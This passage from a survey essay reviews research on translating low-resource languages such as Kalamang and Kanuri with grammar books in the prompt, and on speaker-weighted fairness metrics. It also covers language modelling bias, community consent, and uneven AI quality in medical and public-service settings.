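Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, tested this with invented languages. Their prompts contained only paired rules, of the following kind:

| Rule | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Order in the verb phrase | verb, object | object, verb |
| "I" | I | *watashi wa* |
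| "open" | open | *akemasu* |
| "the box" | the box | *hako wo* |

Together, these rules turn "I open the box" into Japanese *watashi wa hako wo akemasu*. The actual test used made-up words, so no model could have seen the languages before. A translation counted only if it was exactly right.

GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the number of rules approached the several thousand that a human language needs, and also fell on sentences longer than 20 words. Changing the word order made almost no difference, but verb endings that agree with the subject made translation harder. The most common errors were choosing the wrong word, inventing one, or leaving one untranslated.

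Unlike Aycock and colleagues, Petty and colleagues conclude that models can use grammatical descriptions, but the two results are compatible. A formal rule that pairs two word orders is much easier to apply than several pages of prose written for linguists, and GPT-5 is a much stronger model than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Prose or examples may also be less effective than a formal rule at overriding a model's defaults. *Rashid* (2026) reports that when a prompt included a translation in a related language as a guide to word order, the model often used an English-like order instead.

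This suggests rewriting grammars in a more usable form. Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, had a model turn the explanations in three grammars into short formal rules. They used the rules to make new sentences by swapping words in the books' examples, then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on the results. For Kalamang, the average score for translation into English rose from 12.7 with the original sentences alone to 14.7. The best of 32 versions reached 21.5, but picking the best afterwards exaggerates the benefit. Putting sections of the grammar in the prompt scored higher than any of them, at 27.8.

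### Results in other languages

The same experiment shows that Kalamang may be an unusually favourable case. These are chrF++ scores into English for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Language | No material | Grammar sections in the prompt | Trained on the book's sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalamang | 11.3 | 27.8 | 12.7 |
| Tuatschin (Switzerland) | 22.3 | 23.5 | 26.4 |
| Mandan (United States) | 10.5 | 11.2 | 13.1 |

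Ravikumar and colleagues suggest that a grammar in the prompt helps most when the model has no prior ability in the language. This fits the results for Tuatschin, a variety of Romansh, but not those for Mandan, in which the model had no more prior ability than in Kalamang. Vocabulary may explain the results better. The researchers had 2,558 dictionary entries for Kalamang but only 459 for Mandan, whose long words combine many parts and so rarely recur in the same form.

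Aycock and colleagues found no benefit from giving Gemini a whole grammar for Nepali or Guarani, two languages it could already translate to some extent. Its score barely changed for translation into Nepali, from 42.5 to 42.6, and fell from 26.6 to 22.2 for translation into Guarani.

Kanuri, a verb-final language with nearly ten million speakers around Lake Chad, provides the most realistic test. Shaw and colleagues wrote new English sentences, many of them much longer than those in the Kalamang test, and had native speakers translate them. One set used words from a dictionary and the other used health and humanitarian terms. They also tested simple sentences from a language textbook. GPT-4.1 always had a dictionary or glossary for the two new sets, except in the "no material" column. These are its chrF scores into Kanuri, with those of a linguist who did not know the language:

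| Sentences | No material | Grammar with its examples | Examples only | Linguist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | – | 27.4 | 32.6 | – |
| Humanitarian | 16.0 | 23.4 | 24.3 | – |
| Dictionary words | 13.6 | 17.7 | 19.2 | 19.3 |

Even the textbook sentences scored far below Kalamang's 58. Speakers also compared the model's translations with those of other native speakers. A score of 100 would mean that they chose each equally often, and the model scored at most 15 for fluency and 35 for accuracy. One sentence advised staying away from people who shout in public. Translated back into English, the model's version read "Whoever constantly investigates where meetings are being held should always be informed."

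The linguist did no better than the model, so the books themselves may partly limit translation quality. They are written to describe a language rather than to teach people to translate into it.

### Contamination and the small test

Contamination means that a model's training data included test material or text very close to it. This is a risk for Kalamang because the published edition of *A grammar of Kalamang* (Visser, 2022) and its source files are free online. *SIEVE* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, leaves out sample questions to avoid leaking them.

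So far, contamination seems to explain little of the success. GPT-5.2 scored only 12.0 without help on 500 test sentences that Ravikumar and colleagues took from the published grammar. It should have done much better if it had memorised the book. It could still have learned something that helps only when the grammar is in the prompt, but that would not explain GPT-5's success with invented languages.

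The test's small size is a bigger problem. With 50 sentences in each direction, the standard error of GPT-4.1's score is about three points, so its score is effectively tied with Gemini's and the human learner's. There was also only one learner, who may have picked up some Kalamang from the test sentences. In Google's later evaluation, that learner rated both the models' translations and their own. Aycock and colleagues didn't use human judges because they could not realistically recruit proficient Kalamang speakers.

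Scores in different languages are also hard to compare. Chen, He and colleagues warn in *Translation or Recitation?* that an apparent breakthrough may come from how a benchmark was built rather than from a better method. Kalamang's scores are probably high partly because the test sentences are short and resemble the examples supplied.

### Languages with less material than Kalamang

Kalamang has few speakers but is unusually well documented. Aycock and colleagues report more than 3,000 translated sentences, a dictionary of over 3,000 definitions and a 500-page grammar. Most languages have no full grammar, and many have at most a word list.

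Many of the existing grammars are not ready to use either. Ruder notes in *True Zero-shot MT* that grammars of hundreds of languages are publicly available, but older ones are often scans. Shaw and colleagues had to scan the 373-page Kanuri grammar and correct the text by hand. Šnajdr and colleagues worked from the source files of openly licensed grammars, and a strict filter they tried for removing badly extracted sentences left only 20 sentences for Kalamang and 11 for Japhug.

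For a language with a grammar book but few translated sentences, the easiest first step is to extract the examples in the book. After that, more translated sentences would probably help translation more than a fuller description of the language. In Aycock and colleagues' experiment, adding 400 sentence pairs to the book and word list raised Gemini's score by 5.4 points for translation into Kalamang and 6.5 points for translation into English. These gains were larger than any gain from adding 81,000 words of explanations to the book's examples, though the extra pairs may have resembled the test sentences.

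Material in the prompt can therefore partly make up for a language's absence from the training data. With a good grammar, a dictionary and a few hundred sentences, a model can translate simple sentences about as well as a beginner with the same books. The Kanuri results suggest that this is not yet good enough for medical advice. If a language has only a word list, there is also much less to put in the prompt.

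## Which speakers lose, and what fair coverage would mean

A better translator for Kalamang would help about 130 people at most, while the same improvement for Kanuri could help nearly ten million. An average over languages counts the two improvements equally. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2022) proposes a score with an adjustable weight for the number of speakers.

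### The speaker-weighted score

The first step is to work out the utility of a technology in each language, which is its performance divided by the best possible performance. If a question-answering system scores 60 out of 100 in Thai, its utility there is 0.6. Where there is no attainable maximum, the best result in any language takes its place. The global score is then

*M*(τ) = Σ *d* × *u*, with *d* = *n*^τ / Σ *n*^τ,

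where *u* is a language's utility, *n* its number of speakers and *d* its weight. If τ is 1, every speaker counts equally. If τ is 0, every language does.

Suppose the world had three languages, with 1 billion, 10 million and 10,000 speakers, and utilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. At τ = 1, the score is (0.9 × 1,000,000,000 + 0.5 × 10,000,000 + 0.1 × 10,000) / 1,010,010,000, or about 0.90. At τ = 0, it is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or 0.50. The last three columns below show how much the score would rise if one of the languages reached a utility of 1:

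| τ | Score | Largest language | Middle language | Smallest language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.005 | 0.00001 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.091 | 0.045 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.060 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.033 | 0.167 | 0.300 |

At τ = 1, the best investment is to perfect the technology for the billion people it already serves well. The middle language becomes the best investment only when τ is fairly low.

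Blasi and colleagues found a similar shift with real languages. Weighting by number of speakers put Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish at the top of the list of languages to improve. Intermediate values of τ favoured languages such as Amharic, Yoruba, Kurdish and Oromo, and values near 0 favoured very small ones such as Aimele in Papua New Guinea. The choice of τ is a value judgement, so it can't be determined from data.

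Their results by task come from papers published up to about 2021:

| Task | Languages with results | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Speech synthesis | Over 630 | About half as good as English in most |
| Producing word forms | About 140 | Mostly very good |
| Translation to or from English | 101 | 0.25 to 0.27 at τ = 1, about 0.005 at τ = 0 |
| Parsing | About 90 | Mostly very good |
| Question answering | 17 | Very low at τ = 0 |
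| Whether one sentence follows from another | 15 | Very low at τ = 0 |

The scores at τ = 0 mostly reflect missing results. Even perfect translation in all 101 languages would score only 0.016, because the calculation includes about 6,500 languages. The translation scores at τ = 1 are probably too low. Blasi and colleagues divided each BLEU score by 70, a result for Serbian and Croatian, which are mutually intelligible. A perfect translator between English and Burmese might not reach 70. Coverage and quality have both improved a great deal since then, so the scores are more dated than the method.

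### What attracts research

Blasi and colleagues also found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of NLP papers about it better than the number of speakers did. For example, German has 30 million speakers and Uzbek has 28 million, by estimates that seem to leave out people who also know English, but the survey found 58 results for translation between German and English and none for Uzbek.

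The economic measure is crude. It assigns Nahuatl speakers 1.3% of Mexico's GDP because they are 1.3% of its population, although they are probably poorer than the average Mexican. Academic incentives don't correct the imbalance either, because papers that cover more languages aren't cited more.

*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a newer count of the models on Hugging Face for 6,003 languages. Among languages with at least one model, those with ten times as many speakers typically had only about twice as many models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with 31 million. Chittagonian, a language of Bangladesh with about 13 million speakers, had one.

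Occhini and colleagues conclude that the gap is widening exponentially. This is true of the number of models, since English gained up to 50,000 in one year while some African languages gained about four. The gap in usefulness may not have widened at the same rate, because another English model adds little for English speakers, as the paper notes, and one good multilingual model can help Igbo speakers a lot.

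Low dataset counts can also reflect poor record-keeping. In *Beyond Catalogue Counts*, Tan and Duan (2026) searched the research literature for datasets in 141 widely spoken languages that had at most one catalogued dataset per ten million speakers. They found 609 in 53 of these languages, though only 356 were still openly accessible.

### Three targets for fair coverage

Suppose a project like Universal Dependencies could pay for one more treebank, and the candidates were Swahili, Kalamang and Tariana, the Arawakan language from Brazil. Three reasonable targets lead to three different choices:

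| Target | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per speaker | Swahili | It has about 80 million speakers, including second-language ones |
| Equal weight per language | Kalamang | All three count the same, so cost decides, and Kalamang already has glossed sentences free online |
| Equal weight per feature value | Tariana | Ploeger and colleagues' algorithm picked it as the language that would add most grammatical diversity |

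The case for prioritizing languages by number of speakers is that technology exists to serve people, and a Swahili speaker matters as much as a Tariana speaker. This approach also gets results quickly. *Babel* (2025) presents a multilingual model whose 25 languages were chosen this way, and estimates their reach at about 7 billion people, though this may count some bilingual people twice. The drawback is that the remaining languages, more than 99% of the total, might never be covered. Counting speakers also ignores whether they have an alternative. Someone who speaks only Oromo gains more from an Oromo system than a bilingual person does.

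Equal weight per language protects small communities. The United Nations recognises the right of Indigenous peoples to use, develop and pass on their languages, and this right does not depend on how many speakers are left. But equal weighting gives 130 Kalamang speakers, most of whom presumably also know some form of Malay, the same weight as 80 million Swahili speakers. It also depends on which varieties a catalogue counts as separate languages, so splitting Croatian from Serbian doubles their combined weight without helping anyone.

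Giving each feature value equal weight is the best way to find where a method fails. If a parser has never been exposed to a particular way of marking negation, adding one language that uses it is more informative than adding a tenth Slavic language. However, this weighting ignores how many people speak each language, and its results depend on the atlas used. WALS, for example, would give a lot of weight to the position of negative words. The benefit to speakers is also indirect. A Tariana treebank would help speakers of other languages only if what the parser learned transferred to those languages, and grammar seems to matter less for transfer than pretraining text does.

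These targets suit different purposes. Feature values are a sensible basis for choosing test languages. Speaker numbers are a sensible basis for deciding where to improve a product, with τ well below 1 so that languages like Oromo are also prioritized. Equal weight per language makes most sense as a minimum, such as a keyboard and a dictionary for every community that wants them.

### A preference that more data would not remove

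Bella, Helm and colleagues (2024) argue in *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity* that adding data for a language is not always enough for a system to serve it properly. All three targets are based on the assumption that it is. The paper uses "language modelling bias" to mean a system's uneven performance across languages under similar test conditions, and it focuses mainly on causes in the system's design.

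Their clearest example is multilingual dictionary databases, several of which link words across languages through a list of English meanings. Swahili and Japanese each have separate words for uncooked rice (*mchele* in Swahili) and cooked rice. English has only "rice", so a database built on English meanings links all four words to each other, wrongly matching uncooked rice in one language with cooked rice in the other. Adding more Swahili words would not help, because the database has nowhere to record the distinction.

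Translation through English causes a similar loss. French *cousine* means a female cousin, but English "cousin" can be either sex, so the Italian translation may be *cugino*, a male cousin. The problem also occurs in one-step translation. Bella and colleagues report that leading systems translated "My brother is three years younger than me" as "My elder brother is three years younger than me" in languages such as Hungarian and Korean, which normally use different words for older and younger brothers.

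They measure the bias as the standard deviation of a system's performance across languages divided by the mean. For Google Translate, they used 50 English sentences with kinship terms and scored how far the meaning of each translated term was from the correct one, so lower is better:

| Target language | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Russian | 0.34 |
| Japanese | 0.38 |
| Korean | 0.90 |
| Hungarian | 1.06 |
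| Mongolian | 1.12 |

The mean is 0.76 and the standard deviation 0.37, which gives a bias of 0.49. This figure doesn't show whether the bias comes from the system's design or its data, because Google presumably had far more Russian text than Mongolian. Japanese also distinguishes older from younger brothers, yet it scored almost as well as Russian, so the system's design can handle the distinction.

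The argument is convincing for databases, where one can see which distinctions are left out. Bella and colleagues calculated a bias of 0.120 for one database built on English meanings and zero for their own, which they designed to avoid the problem. The argument is weaker for language models, which have no fixed list of meanings and can learn from context. On one question-answering test in 12 languages, the bias of Google's PaLM models fell from 0.31 for the smallest to 0.05 for PaLM 2. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison largely reflects training data.

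### Do communities want the technology?

The linguist Steven Bird raises a more basic objection in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020). In Bella and colleagues' summary, he argues that Western researchers set the goals for small languages by themselves and then supply the technology, involving native speakers as annotators at most. Many people use a local language at home and a trade language, such as Hausa, Hindi or Swahili, with outsiders. They may be content with a chatbot in the trade language and want something different for the local one, such as recordings of elders or material for teaching children. Bird recommends designing technology with a community, starting from its goals.

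This is a serious problem for the speaker-weighted score. Blasi and colleagues call the weight *d* "demand", but it is based only on the number of speakers, not on what they want. They do not claim that the score can replace an assessment of each community's needs. Occhini and colleagues add a similar caution to their index of which languages are ready for AI. They found 597 languages that meet the conditions for AI but have fewer than three models or other language technologies, and they stress that readiness does not show that the speakers want such technologies.

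Masakhane, the African research community behind MasakhaNER, offers a practical reply to the objection that outsiders impose language technology on speakers. Its members recruit people from the language communities to do the research, or at least pass on the skills where that isn't possible, and they rely on human judgement as well as automatic scores. It is hard to say that a translation system was imposed on speakers of Yoruba or isiXhosa if they chose to build it.

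The two positions mostly concern different communities, so they conflict less than they seem to. Bird writes largely about small Indigenous groups. Bella and colleagues point out that languages such as Swahili and Hausa have tens of millions of speakers and some official support, so their speakers are in a much stronger position. Still, volunteers who enjoy language technology are not a random sample of a community, and their enthusiasm doesn't mean the community consents. Ownership matters too. In LiveLanguage, Bella and colleagues' project, local institutions set the goals and keep the rights to the data.

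Participation also seems to improve the data. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* found that communities had built most of the benchmarks that best reflected local knowledge and customs. But few benchmarks provide enough information to judge how contributors were treated. Only 17 of the 51 disclosed anything about pay, and eight described annotators' backgrounds.

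### Who uses chatbots, and in which language

*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compares AI use in 147 countries and territories. In countries whose main language is low-resource, 9.9% of working-age people used AI, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, the researchers estimate that language accounts for 2.1 percentage points of the difference, which they describe as a shortfall of about 20% (95% confidence interval: 4% to 38%).

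The estimate is fragile because its interval included zero under two of the four statistical methods tried. The classification of countries, which assigns each one a single dominant language, is also questionable. Benin and the Democratic Republic of the Congo count as high-resource, presumably because French is official there, but Côte d'Ivoire, where French is also official, counts as low-resource. The study measured the difference in use, but how much of it is due to language is much less certain.

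Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, analysed the languages people typed in 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free chatbot from April to September 2024. In Africa and Asia, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was larger than the estimated share of the population that knows English. African languages hardly appeared. Languages in which models scored below about 65 on a standard knowledge test generally had less than a hundredth as many users as English.

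People may have avoided their own languages because the chatbot was bad at them, or because they were doing schoolwork in English. In the same data, schoolwork was the most common use in most countries, especially poor ones, and many African schools teach in English. Daepp and Slaughter do not claim to have found the cause, and models have improved since 2024.

Uneven use can in turn affect development, because companies learn from their users. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection from a site where people try out and compare models. English made up 76% of them, although only about 26% of internet users are English speakers. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian accounted for one conversation each. Developers who tune a model to please these users will learn very little about what Hindi speakers prefer.

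### Errors in medical information

The best evidence of worse service comes from hospitals. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (2025) compared AI and human translations of the instructions that patients take home. Professional translators, who did not know which was which, checked 148 sections of each kind per language. These are the shares of sections with errors that could affect a patient's care:

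| Language | AI | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

A Somali speaker would therefore get a far worse AI translation than a Spanish speaker. The amount of available text can't be the only reason, because Chinese has much more text than Vietnamese, yet its translations were worse. These figures describe errors in texts, so they show a risk to patients but not how many were harmed.

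Results vary with the tool and the definition of an error. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* found no harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's Albanian, Portuguese or Vietnamese translations. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, a small study of real clinic conversations, found that clinically significant errors were common.

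A language gap can also come from the test itself. *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* found differences between English, Spanish and Chinese, but they shrank and lost statistical significance when the questions matched in meaning. Some differences remain in recent models, even for a well-resourced language like Chinese. In *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, a study of questions about a hip disease, ChatGPT-5.6-Sol gave less practical advice in Chinese than in English and left out minor safety information more often.

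A model may work less well in a low-resource language than in English and still be better than the local alternative. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and had experts rate answers from five models and from local doctors and nurses. On a five-point scale, four of the models scored an average of 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English, but still higher than the clinicians. The fifth, Meditron, gave unusable answers in Kinyarwanda, and the researchers left it out of that comparison.

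The drop of 0.15 is only approximate, because the models answered different questions in the two languages. The raters also seemed to prefer the models' longer answers to the clinicians' brief ones. They judged written advice, so it is still unknown whether patients would get better care. Even so, the study is good evidence against the assumption that models are always useless or harmful in low-resource languages.

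### Public services and moderation

In the European Union, people have a legal right to write to its institutions in any of the 24 official languages and get an answer in the same one. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, tested whether models could support this. The models played 14 dialogue games, such as describing a word without using certain other words, and got a score from 0 to 100 for following the rules and succeeding:

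| Language | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.2 | Gemma 4 26B | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.8 | 65.6 | 50.6 | 54.6 |
| Romanian | 74.1 | 61.9 | 43.0 | 36.0 |
| Irish | 84.9 | 40.5 | 16.9 | 19.3 |
| Maltese | 92.0 | 45.4 | 34.2 | 12.3 |

GPT-5.4 did as well in Maltese as in English, but the three open-weight models did far worse. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, perhaps to protect personal data, would therefore serve Maltese speakers badly. Poor results in Maltese would barely lower an average weighted by number of speakers, because the language has only about half a million.

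An earlier GPT model translated the games and a Claude model checked them, which might have given the two companies' newer models a slight advantage. Native speakers checked only six of the languages, which did not include Irish or Maltese, but GPT-5.4's high score shows that the Maltese games were playable. The experiment measured how well the models played games, not the quality of any public service, so harm to citizens is an inference.

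It is hard to judge how well content moderation systems work in low-resource languages, because benchmarks contain almost no safety tests in those languages. If a filter missed threats in Oromo, its developers might not notice until users complained.
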